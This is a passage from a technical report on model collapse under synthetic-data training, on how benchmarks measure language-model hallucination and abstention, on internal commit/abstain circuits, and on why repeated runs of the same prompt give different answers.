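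Accumulation does not protect every kind of model either. Barzilai and Shamir (*When Models Don't Collapse*, 2025) proved that maximum likelihood avoids collapse with accumulating data under fairly standard statistical assumptions, even as the share of real data approaches zero. They also constructed models that break some of those assumptions and collapse arbitrarily quickly, even though the original data stays in the training set.

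### How a small synthetic share can stop progress

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Model Collapse*, also studied regression but compared synthetic data with the improvement that more real data would bring. In their model, a fixed share *p* of the training data is synthetic, and the synthetic points follow a slightly different line from the real ones. With a great deal of data, the fitted line settles between the two, displaced from the true line by a fraction *p* of the gap. In the simplest case, when the number of examples *n* is much larger than the number of inputs *d*, the squared error is roughly

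$$\text{error} \approx \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + p^2 c^2$$

Here σ² is the noise and *c*² is the squared gap between the lines. More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so the error cannot fall below a fixed level.

Dohmatob and colleagues report that as little as one synthetic example per 1,000 can cause collapse. That is correct, but the error floor may be very low. Suppose *c*² is 1 and σ²*d* is 100. If 10% of the examples are synthetic, the floor is 0.01, which equals the ordinary error at 10,000 examples. If one in 1,000 is synthetic, the floor is one millionth, and the ordinary error falls to that level only at 100 million examples.

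The result also requires the gap between synthetic and real data to stay the same as the amount of data grows. In the setup of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, the synthetic data are wrong only because earlier models had limited samples, so larger batches reduce the gap. A persistent gap is more plausible when models share a systematic error that extra data do not correct, such as the same wrong date. Dohmatob and colleagues define synthetic data as any data whose distribution differs from the real one, so their theorem would apply equally to outdated articles written by people.

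Giving synthetic examples less weight does not generally remove the floor. A more elaborate procedure that repeatedly mixes real data back in can reduce the problem, but the supply of real data must grow at least as fast as the synthetic data. Poor synthetic data usually harm larger models more, although the theory predicts that this can reverse once a model is large enough to fit every training example. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that the safe share of synthetic data depends on the task, so a limit found for one task may not hold for another.

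### One data point from outside

A result from physics appears to support the opposite conclusion. In *Lost in Retraining*, Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) studied exponential families, a broad class of statistical models that includes the bell curve and the coin toss. The researchers, from King's College London, the Norwegian university NTNU and the International Centre for Theoretical Physics (ICTP) in Trieste, published the work in *Physical Review Letters* in 2026.

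A simple model of a coin has one parameter, the probability of heads. The first model starts at 60% and generates 100 tosses, and the share of heads among them becomes the next model's probability. That share will be 60% on average, but in any one run it may be 57% or 64%, and the next generation starts from there. This process is a martingale, meaning that the expected next value always equals the present one. Eventually a sample comes out all heads or all tails, and the next model gives the other side a probability of zero, so that side never appears again. The probability of ending at all heads is 60%, the same as the starting share.

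If the training data in every generation also includes one toss of a real coin, a model stuck at all heads will eventually receive a tail, and its estimate will start changing again. Jangjoo and colleagues proved that for some models, including this one, a single outside data point per generation prevents permanent collapse, however many samples the model generates itself. A prior, which pulls the fit towards values chosen in advance, can also prevent collapse, but in their model of random counts the prior they tried did not, while one outside count did.

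The theorem guarantees only that the model keeps moving, and the model may still be far from the truth most of the time. This is a much weaker result than Roudi's claim, quoted in King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI data cannibalism*, that one added point prevents models "from generating gibberish". If the real coin is fair and each generation adds one outside toss to a large number of the model's own, the paper's formula implies that in the long run the model's probability of heads is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. A developer would need around 100 outside tosses in every generation to keep that probability between about 43% and 57% for 95% of the time.

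The result also assumes that each model generates data exactly according to its probabilities, and chatbots often do not. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (2024) showed that at low temperature a single output comes to dominate from almost any starting point, even if a limited amount of outside data enters in each generation. The earlier example of three dates, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, shows why. If each generation learns its predecessor's output perfectly and then writes at a temperature of 0.5, the leading date rises to 78% of the output in the first generation, 94% in the second and over 99% in the third, without any sampling error.

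### The dispute over definitions

The main results hardly contradict one another once their definitions and assumptions are side by side.

| Result | What counts as collapse | Verdict | Assumption that decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues, bell curve | Variance falls to zero, and the expected distance from the original grows without limit | Certain | Each generation trains only on a fixed number of samples from the last |
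| Gerstgrasser and colleagues, regression | Error grows without limit | Avoided | All earlier data stay in the training set |
| Dohmatob and colleagues, regression | More data stop reducing the error | Occurs | The synthetic share and its mismatch with real data do not shrink |
| Jangjoo and colleagues, exponential families | The model gets stuck producing only a few possibilities | Avoided in some families | Outside data, or a suitable prior, enter in every generation |

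Schaeffer and colleagues drew their eight definitions from 28 papers, and whether a result counts as collapse can depend on which definition is used. In one experiment on images of faces, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it reported collapse because they counted any increase in error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues looked at the same graph and concluded that collapse had not occurred, because the error had stopped growing. If any increase counts, their own regression model also collapses, since its error ends up 64% above the first model's.

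Schaeffer and colleagues also found definitions shifting within a single paper. Shumailov and colleagues introduce collapse as the loss of tails and variety, but part of their theorem about the bell curve concerns its expected distance from the original. That distance grows without limit because the centre of the curve drifts away, not because the curve narrows. The growth also depends on how the variance is estimated. Maximum likelihood divides by 100 instead of 99, and the expected squared drift of the centre then never exceeds the original variance, so the distance stays bounded even though the curve's variance still vanishes.

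For public information, the loss of tails probably matters most, because the tail includes obscure people, local events and minority languages. Accumulating data also offers the least reassurance under this definition of collapse. The proofs that accumulated data avert collapse mostly concern average error, which can stay low while a model gets worse on rare cases. Schaeffer and colleagues note that researchers have not connected the other definitions to whether data accumulate.

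### From simple models to language models

A table of frequencies gives zero probability to anything absent from its data, but a language model gives some probability to almost any sentence. The model can therefore recover a lost item that follows a pattern, such as the sum of two large numbers. It could recover a lost birthday only by a lucky guess, so the rare-item calculation applies better to arbitrary facts than to skills.

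The simple models also leave out selection. In most of them, every output is equally likely to enter the next training set, but in practice people choose what to publish and developers filter what they collect. Selection could slow collapse if people discard errors, or speed it up if they all prefer the same kind of answer. The web also contains the output of many models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that train on one another's output, and finds that collapse depends on whether a chain of training links connects a model to an unstable source. In one of its examples, a model trained only on synthetic data does not collapse, because the model that supplies the data draws only on stable sources.

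Jangjoo and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks have far more parameters than classical statistics assumes and work in a very different regime. According to ICTP, Marsili describes the process they studied as "simple and stylised". Researchers can use the formulas as a guide to what to look for in training runs of real language models, but not to predict how fast such a model will deteriorate. Applying the formulas also requires estimates of how much AI-generated text real training sets contain.

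None of these mathematical models represents whether a statement is true, either. A bell curve can become narrower or drift, but it contains no statements that could be false. A language model could lose most of its variety and still answer common questions accurately, or keep its variety and get many of them wrong. If a rare fact disappears from the training data, the language model gives a false answer only if it guesses instead of abstaining, and the mathematics of collapse does not cover which of these it does.

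## Controlled tests: how often models invent answers and what happens inside them

The theoretical bounds depend on quantities such as the singleton rate, which outsiders can't calculate for a commercial model because they don't have its training text. Researchers can instead ask the model questions and count its errors. If its parameters are public, they can also alter parts of the network and see whether it invents answers more or less often.

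### Short factual tests

In the simplest test, researchers ask a model thousands of short questions, each with one right answer, and do not let it search the web. OpenAI's SimpleQA, which Kalai and colleagues used in their scoring experiment, established this format in 2024. OpenAI chose questions that its models at the time tended to get wrong. By February 2026, the best model in that experiment was getting most of them right, so researchers needed harder questions.

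*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The team works at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. A language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces one of them, about the year in which the philosopher Paul Redding introduced the phrase "the myth of the endogenously given". Under the instructions, the model should give only the answer, and admitting ignorance is better than getting the answer wrong.

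In October 2026 the company launched a revised version with 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it removed questions that had become too easy and 600 that it had already published, corrected ambiguous questions and added new ones. Scores on the two versions are therefore not directly comparable. Each model answers each question once, and another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, grades the reply as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, so a model loses no points for declining to answer.

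### One name for several rates

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among the replies that were not correct, and not among all replies. Suppose a model answers 57% of questions correctly and gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining on nine-tenths of the rest. Its hallucination rate is 90%, but the share of all its answers that are wrong is

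$$0.9 \times (100\% - 57\%) = 38.7\%$$

Other researchers divide the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model attempted. The table shows all three rates for this example and for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's leading public model in December 2026.

| Wrong answers as a share of | Worked example | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that were not correct | 90% | about 57% |
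| All questions | 39% | about 12% |
| Questions attempted | 40% | about 13% |

The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were close to the worked example. In April 2026 Artificial Analysis put its accuracy at 57% and its net score at 20, so it answered about 37% of the questions wrongly. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same accuracy, 55%, but a net score of 33, so it answered only about 22% wrongly. The two models differed mostly in how often they guessed.

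The published rate can also rise when a model improves. If Claude Fable 5.2 gave a correct answer instead of abstaining on one question in every hundred, it would make no new errors, but its rate would rise from about 57% to 60%, because the same errors would be a larger share of the questions it didn't answer correctly. Something similar happened in September 2026, on the older version of the test. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, against 63.6% for Claude Fable 5. But accuracy had also risen, from 65.4% to 67.2%, while the share of all questions answered wrongly had grown only from about 22% to about 24%, and the net scores were level.

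### Scores at the end of 2026

Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy and the highest net score in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in December 2026. It got 79% of questions right and had a net score of 67, which implies that it got about 12% of them wrong. The remaining 9% or so were abstentions and partial answers. So even the most accurate model gave wrong answers to more than half of the questions it didn't get right.

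Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. Whatever their accuracy, they gave wrong answers to at most 4% of the questions. A year earlier, Artificial Analysis (2025) listed Meta's Llama 3.1 405B among the models with the lowest rates, at 51%. The questions have changed, but a fall that large probably reflects a change in how some developers train their models.

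LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, was third lowest at 8%. A model that small presumably knows few of the answers, so it must have abstained on most of the test. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that accuracy was strongly related to size among models with public parameters. A very small model can learn to abstain, even though knowing more facts seems to require a bigger one.

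### Working from a supplied document

Summarisation tests check a model's output against a supplied document rather than against facts about the world. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, call this standard source faithfulness, as distinct from factuality. On a well-known leaderboard run by the company Vectara, models summarise supplied articles, and a separate program checks whether each article supports its summary. A 5% rate on this leaderboard means that one summary in twenty contains something the article does not support. It is not comparable to a 5% rate on AA-Omniscience, where the model is given no document. Artificial Analysis applies a stricter rule to legal work, giving no credit if the work contains a material hallucination when checked against the source documents, even if it meets every other requirement.

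Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, measured how much models' answers change when the prompt includes the right document. They built 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both people, then adds one fact that rules out one of them. Their example describes a physicist who did not formulate the theory of special relativity and asks the model to choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. The models answered without web search, once with only the two names to choose from and again with full profiles of both scientists in the prompt.

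| Model and setting | Errors, names only | Errors, profiles supplied | Share of names-only errors made despite knowing both facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 0.2% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 0% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 37.2% | 3.4% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | 10.6% | 0% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 0% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 0% | 53% |
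| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.5% | 0% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.1% | 0% | 80% |

With the profiles in front of them, the models made almost no errors. This is close to the best that retrieval could do, because the researchers supplied complete, relevant profiles of the right people. (The ranking of models is less reliable. Gemini helped to write the questions, which may have favoured it.)

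A real search can fail in more ways. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, divides it into three decisions: what evidence to look for, which source to trust, and which retrieved passages to use. An early mistake can spoil the later steps. For example, if a search for one fact returns the wrong person, the model may use later searches to assemble a coherent answer about that person. How well a model uses a passage also depends on where it sits in a long prompt.

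Trust is the hardest of the three for a model that answers questions about public affairs. Huang describes experiments in which models readily accepted a coherent but false account that contradicted their training, when it was the only outside account they had. Several pages that agree may not help either, since they may all derive from one article. One system, ASTUTE RAG, labels each passage with its source so that the model can weigh them. The labels raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points on one set of questions and lowered it by 0.7 on another, for an overall gain of 0.6. Some methods adjust the token probabilities to make a model rely more on the supplied passage, which also makes the model more likely to repeat a wrong date if the passage contains one.

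### What happens inside the network

Many studies of hallucination inside models use probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict from the numbers passing through a network whether the model's answer will be right. If a probe succeeds, those numbers contain information about the answer's correctness, but the model may not use that information. To find out what the model uses, researchers have to change something inside it and see whether its answers change.

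*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 study by Anthropic of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, traced which internal features, meaning recurring patterns of activity, influenced the model's reply to a question about a person. A group of "can't answer" features was active by default. A familiar name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, activated "known answer" features that suppressed this group, and the model answered. When the name was made up, such as "Michael Batkin", the group stayed active and the model said it didn't know. The researchers then artificially activated the "known answer" features while asking about Batkin, and the model fairly consistently replied that he played chess.

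This suggests that a natural hallucination could arise when a name is familiar enough to switch off the default even though the model lacks the particular fact in the question. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. This explanation fits well with the theory of arbitrary facts, in which a person can appear many times in the training text without any mention of their birthday, but it is based on one model and a handful of prompts.

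Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for a similar mechanism in ten smaller models with public parameters. The models came from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families and had between 3 billion and 14 billion parameters. The questions came from three collections that mix answerable questions with unanswerable ones, for instance because a necessary document is missing. Nguyen and colleagues measured each model's leaning just before it wrote its first token:

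$$\Delta = z_{\text{commit}} - z_{\text{abstain}}$$

The first term is the raw score of the most likely token to begin an answer, and the second is the score of the most likely token to begin an abstention, such as "I don't know". A positive Δ means that the model tends to answer. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a Δ of 3.25, so at a temperature of 1 the answering token was about 26 times as likely as the abstaining one. The sign of Δ matched whether the models answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases. On average, Δ was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

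Δ is the sum of contributions from the network's attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and its feed-forward blocks, which process the information at each token. To find which of these components mattered, the researchers gave each one an adjustable setting from 0 (off) to 1 (on). They tuned all the settings together to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, first while also pushing every setting towards 1, then while pushing every setting towards 0. Most settings moved as pushed. The "circuit" consists of the components whose settings did not, typically about 5% of the total. The components that promote answering are mostly in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining come later and often fail to reverse the decision.

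The researchers then strengthened the abstention components up to threefold. This cut answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised abstentions on answerable questions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Strengthening the commitment components did the reverse. These components clearly affect whether a model answers, but strengthening them mainly shifts the balance between two kinds of mistake. The labels are also only approximate. Removing the "commitment" components made the models answer *more* often, largely because they became worse at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

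Nguyen and colleagues got better results by training a small classifier to decide from the circuit whether the model should answer. The classifier raised the share of correct decisions from about 69% to 81%, and by about 7 percentage points on two collections it had not seen. The models therefore contained information about whether a question had an answer that they did not fully use when responding. However, most of the gain came from fewer unnecessary abstentions, which fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. If answerable and unanswerable questions were equally common, as the reported averages imply, the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered fell only from about 30% to about 25%.

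The study covers only questions that have no answer in the material available. It does not cover wrong answers to questions that do have one, such as Kalai's birthday, so its scope is narrower than the subtitle, "Why Language Models Hallucinate Instead of Abstaining", suggests.

### Errors despite knowing the facts

Hu and colleagues studied questions that do have an answer, which the model may even know. For each question about two scientists, they also asked the model separately for the fact it needed about each one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 on its low thinking setting got both facts right for 76% of the questions. It still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases, and these mistakes made up 61% of all its errors. The last column of the table gives this share for every model. Across all settings, no more than 5.5% of errors came from questions where the model got both facts wrong.

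Hu and colleagues argue that a common association in the training text, such as the one between relativity and Einstein, overrides the detail that should decide the answer. Every model erred less often when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, which counts against a simple preference for famous names. They conclude that the associations must be more specific, linking a person to a particular prize or institution, for example, but they could not test this without access to the models' training text. They call their evidence behavioural rather than mechanistic because they changed the prompt and watched the answers without looking inside the network.

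Some of the errors may just reflect ordinary run-to-run variability. The models ran on their default settings, which normally make answers partly random, so a model might get a fact right in one run and the comparison wrong in another by chance.

The same group wrote 500 everyday questions in which the prompt contains the deciding detail. Their introductory example is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. Gemini failed on 3.6% of the 500 questions, GPT on 8.8%, Claude on 16.2% and DeepSeek on 36.4%. These errors are more failures of reasoning than invented facts, but they show that models can give confident wrong answers even when the prompt contains the relevant information.

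Such errors are hard to detect from the model alone. Hu and colleagues scored several detectors on Llama 3.1 8B by how often they would rate a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one. Guessing would score 0.5. Detectors that read the network's internal activity scored between 0.57 and 0.66, and those that measured uncertainty scored between 0.53 and 0.58. A detector that could consult the scientists' full profiles scored 0.99.

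### What post-training changes

Post-training can change how often a model guesses without teaching it any facts. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers trained a small model only on mathematics problems, rewarding it for stating its confidence accurately. The improvement in calibration carried over to SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The model's accuracy there was extremely low, but its confidence matched its performance much better than before training, and about as well as in much larger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

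This helps explain why accuracy and hallucination rates can vary independently across models. At least one prominent ranking, Artificial Analysis' overall index of model intelligence, now counts both, giving accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and avoidance of hallucination a weight of 5%.

### Whether longer reasoning makes errors more common

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Results that OpenAI published in April 2025 suggested that this could make answers less accurate. On PersonQA, OpenAI's test of facts about public figures, the older reasoning model o1 had a hallucination rate of 16%, while the newer o3 had 33% and o4-mini 48%. But o3 also gave more correct answers than o1, 59% against 47%, and OpenAI attributed both increases to o3 making more claims overall. The smaller o4-mini got only 36% right, so it had less factual knowledge and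 often guessed.

These numbers can't show that reasoning caused the errors, because the models also differed in size, data and post-training. Yu and colleagues searched 58 papers and reports for a controlled comparison in which a single change improved reasoning but made factual reliability worse, and found none. They say this leaves the question open, but the popular claim that better reasoning brings more hallucination has little support.

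Comparisons within a single model mostly show the opposite. Claude Fable 5.2 has effort settings that control how much it reasons. In Artificial Analysis' results, its accuracy was 77% on "high", 78% on "xhigh" and 79% on "max", with net scores of 64, 65 and 67, so the share of wrong answers stayed at 12 or 13%. In the scientist test, more thinking cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors by about three-quarters but hardly helped GPT-5.2, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse. DeepSeek's errors also fell sharply, though that comparison was between two modes of the system.

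A longer chain of reasoning gives a model more chances to recall a fact and to notice a contradiction. It can't supply a fact that the model never learned, so it should help more with the scientist questions than with an obscure birthday. Nguyen and colleagues also cite large evaluations in which neither longer reasoning nor greater size reliably got models to abstain.

### From test questions to ordinary questions

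None of these rates measures how often a person using an assistant will get a false answer. Test designers choose questions that separate good models from better ones and discard those that every model gets right. When Artificial Analysis removed the easy questions in October 2026, most models' scores fell, although the models had not changed. Even if 12% of Claude Fable 5.2's answers to the remaining questions are wrong, its error rate on questions about the capital of France or the boiling point of water is surely far lower.

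AA-Omniscience can also understate how often models make errors in ordinary use. Its instructions state that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong, which ordinary users seldom tell a model. Each question asks for a single fact, while a real reply may run to several paragraphs, and any sentence could contain an error. Users may also build a false premise into a question or ask about something that happened yesterday. On the other hand, many assistants can search the web, which the test forbids.

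Hu and colleagues chose pairs of scientists because they were easy to confuse, and they warn that their results do not measure how common such errors are in the real world. To estimate that, researchers would need a representative sample of the questions people ask, with a checked answer to each. Companies that run assistants have records of these questions, but the records do not include correct answers, and many of the questions have no authoritative source that could provide them.

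## Repeated-run experiments: how often the same question gets a different answer

AA-Omniscience puts each question to a model once, so its scores don't show whether the model would give the same answer again. Mesut Cicek, a marketing professor, and his colleagues did repeat their questions. They took more than 700 hypotheses from research papers and asked ChatGPT ten times whether research had supported each one. According to Washington State University's *AI gets a D*, ChatGPT was right 76.5% of the time in 2024 and 80% in 2025, but it was consistent across ten identical prompts on only 73% of the statements. It recognised only 16.4% of the false hypotheses, so much of the consistency probably came from a strong tendency to answer "true". The 2024 runs also used an old model, the free version of ChatGPT-3.5, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists are rethinking how much we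 can trust ChatGPT*.

A count like this shows that answers vary but not why, and at least five different causes can produce the variation.

### Five causes of a different answer

The largest cause of differing answers in ordinary use is probably sampling, the random draw of each token. In the earlier example, a model gives three dates with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If two people ask that model, they get different dates 54% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, this falls to 35%.

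Small numerical differences inside the computer can also change an answer, even at temperature zero. The next part of this section explains how.

People also word the same question differently. Each wording is a different series of tokens, so the model may give different probabilities to what follows. Even a trivial change can affect the answer. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) describes a test by Ding in which shuffling the options of multiple-choice questions cut the accuracy of the most common answer from 50% to 29%.

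An assistant that searches the web may find different pages from one day to the next, because sites change and search engines reorder their results. Its answers could then differ even if the model had no randomness. The controlled experiments in this section ran models without search, so they don't measure this effect. Full Fact's daily questioning of chatbots, covered in a later section, comes closer to measuring it.

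Finally, the company may replace the model. In 2026 Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and routed requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, *Humanity's First Exam*, 2026). A provider could also make such a switch without telling anyone. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) cites a method that compares outputs over repeated queries to detect when a provider has substituted a cheaper version. ChatGPT's rise from 76.5% to 80% in the Washington State test may reflect a change of model, but a single repeat a year later isn't enough to separate that from the other causes.

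### How a rounding error changes a word

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces the variation at temperature zero back to how computers add. (Thinking Machines Lab is an AI company.)

A computer keeps only a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose it keeps three. The sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, but the computer has to store it as 1,250. Because it rounds after every addition, the order of the additions can affect the total. An extreme case, which anyone can reproduce on an ordinary computer, is

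$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad\qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

In the first version, the 0.1 disappears when the computer adds it to a number that large. In the second, the two large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains.

A language model computes the score of each candidate token through many long sums. It runs on graphics processors (GPUs), chips with many cores that work in parallel. To use them efficiently, a server groups several users' requests into a batch and processes them together. If the batch is large, each core can work through whole sums by itself. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum into parts, give the parts to different cores and add up the partial results. Splitting the sums changes the order of the additions, which changes the last digits of the scores.

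The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so an answer can depend on how many other people are sending requests at the same time, although the content of their requests does not affect it.

The variation between runs comes from the batch, and the same batch always gives the same output. A common explanation is instead that parallel processes finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab quotes a version of this explanation from a preprint whose wording matches *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025). But when a model writes an answer, it normally performs no operation whose result depends on which core finishes first. When Thinking Machines Lab ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last digit.

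Differences in the last digits usually have no effect, because one token is far more probable than the rest. They matter when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show a case in which two runs produced the same text up to a point. In one run, the next token had a 49.75% probability of being "know" and 43.91% of being "have". In the other, "have" was slightly ahead, at 46.65% to 46.64%. At temperature zero, the first run therefore continued with "know" and the second with "have". After that, the model was continuing two different texts, which could diverge further.

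### How much the numerical effect matters

Thinking Machines Lab gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large model with public parameters, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct outputs, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

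Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. The figure of 80 is the number of different texts, and the test did not measure how often the factual claims changed.

The company then replaced the relevant parts of the software with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 outputs became identical. The fix makes the software slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one. The fix makes answers repeatable but no more accurate, so a model that gets a birthday wrong at temperature zero would give everyone the same wrong date.

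Yuan and colleagues measured how much accuracy varied when they ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. The abstract of their paper, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (NeurIPS 2025), reports "up to 9% variation in accuracy". The 9% is a standard deviation across the set-ups, in percentage points, and comes from the worst case, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 30 competition mathematics problems, so each answer changes the score by 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 1 point.

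The cause was clearly numerical precision. These results used BF16, a common number format that keeps two or three significant digits. With FP32, which keeps about seven, the 9-point difference fell to zero. On the 500 problems, over 90% of the answers diverged at some point between set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. But FP32 doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores the parameters in BF16 and calculates in FP32. It was almost as stable as full FP32 and used 34% less memory.

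Outsiders can't control the batches or the number format of a commercial service, but they can compare its answers with those of a model whose temperature they control. *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models* (Messina and Scotta, 2026) set four hosted models to temperature zero and estimated what temperature would explain the remaining variation. The estimates were 0.075 for OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano, 0.065 for gemini-2.0-flash and 0.015 for grok-3-mini. Claude-sonnet-4 gave identical answers every time, so its estimate was zero. This was a small pilot with old models, and three of them answered only 30 questions each, with a limit of 32 tokens per answer.

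At a temperature as low as 0.075, the second date in the example of the three dates would appear about once in 10,000 answers. With a near-tie such as 49.75% against 43.91%, the second token would be chosen about 16% of the time. Fu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they measured token probabilities directly in four models. Numerical noise noticeably shifted probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 but barely changed those close to 0 or 1. The noise therefore also changes the odds at ordinary temperatures, though the random draw surely adds far more variation there. Numerical effects matter mostly to researchers and auditors who set the temperature to zero and assume that one run is enough.

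### Easy questions asked six times

The broadest recent test of repeated runs is *Humanity's First Exam*, which staff at Google DeepMind and Google Cloud published in November 2026. It has 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change names, the order of clauses or details of the picture but require the same skill. Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models six times on every prompt, with the default settings and no search.

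They report two kinds of score. Pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is correct, and pass^*k* is the probability that all *k* are. If a model gets *c* out of *n* runs right, the estimates are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

where the brackets stand for the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the number on top. Suppose a model gets five of its six runs right. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six. All 15 include at least one right answer, so pass@4 is 100%. Only five of them leave out the wrong answer, so pass^4 is 33%. The model's accuracy on a single attempt is 83%. With three right out of six, pass@4 is still 100%, but pass^4 is zero.

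The study's main score applies the stricter measure to a whole family by multiplying the pass^4 of its four prompts, which gives the probability that all 16 attempts succeed. A single error in a family's 24 runs lowers this score from 100% to 33%.

The table shows four of the 18 models. The last column, calculated from the single-attempt accuracy, shows what the score for 16 attempts would be if every attempt had the same independent chance of failing.

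| Model | One attempt | At least one of 4 | All 4 | All 16 in a family | All 16 if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

The top five models scored between 96% and 98% on one attempt and averaged 85.8% on all 16. That may look like a collapse in reliability, but it is much better than independent errors would produce. A model with 97% accuracy whose errors fell at random would succeed on all 16 attempts only

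$$0.97^{16} \approx 61\%$$

of the time. The real errors are clustered, which means that most prompts almost never cause a failure and a few cause one nearly every time. Imagine a model that always fails on 3% of the prompts and never on the others. Its accuracy on one attempt is also 97%, but repeating a prompt makes no difference, so only the four different prompts count. If the bad prompts are scattered at random among the families, the model passes 0.97⁴, or about 89%, of them. The best real models are closer to this picture than to the random one.

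GPT-6.2 Astra's score for succeeding at least once in four tries is only 0.4 points higher than its score for succeeding in all four, so chance decided very few of its results. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the gap is 31 points. On average across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the family score came from prompts that a model failed on all six runs, and the other half came from prompts that it sometimes got right.

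Errors cluster much more by prompt than by family. If failing one of a family's four prompts had no bearing on the other three, Gemini 4 Carbon would have passed all 16 attempts in 77.4% of the families. It actually did so in 80.5%. For each of the top 12 models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any failures had failures on only one prompt. Many models often failed the same prompt. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 failed runs, compared with 11 for the other three prompts combined. Slightly changing a question may therefore be a better way to check a strong model than repeating it, although some of the variants also change the correct answer, so they are not pure rewordings.

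More reasoning made models more reliable on repeated runs. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its score for all 16 attempts rose from 63.1% to 80.5%. Nearly all of the improvement was in text and symbolic tasks, and its score on visual tasks rose by only about 3 points.

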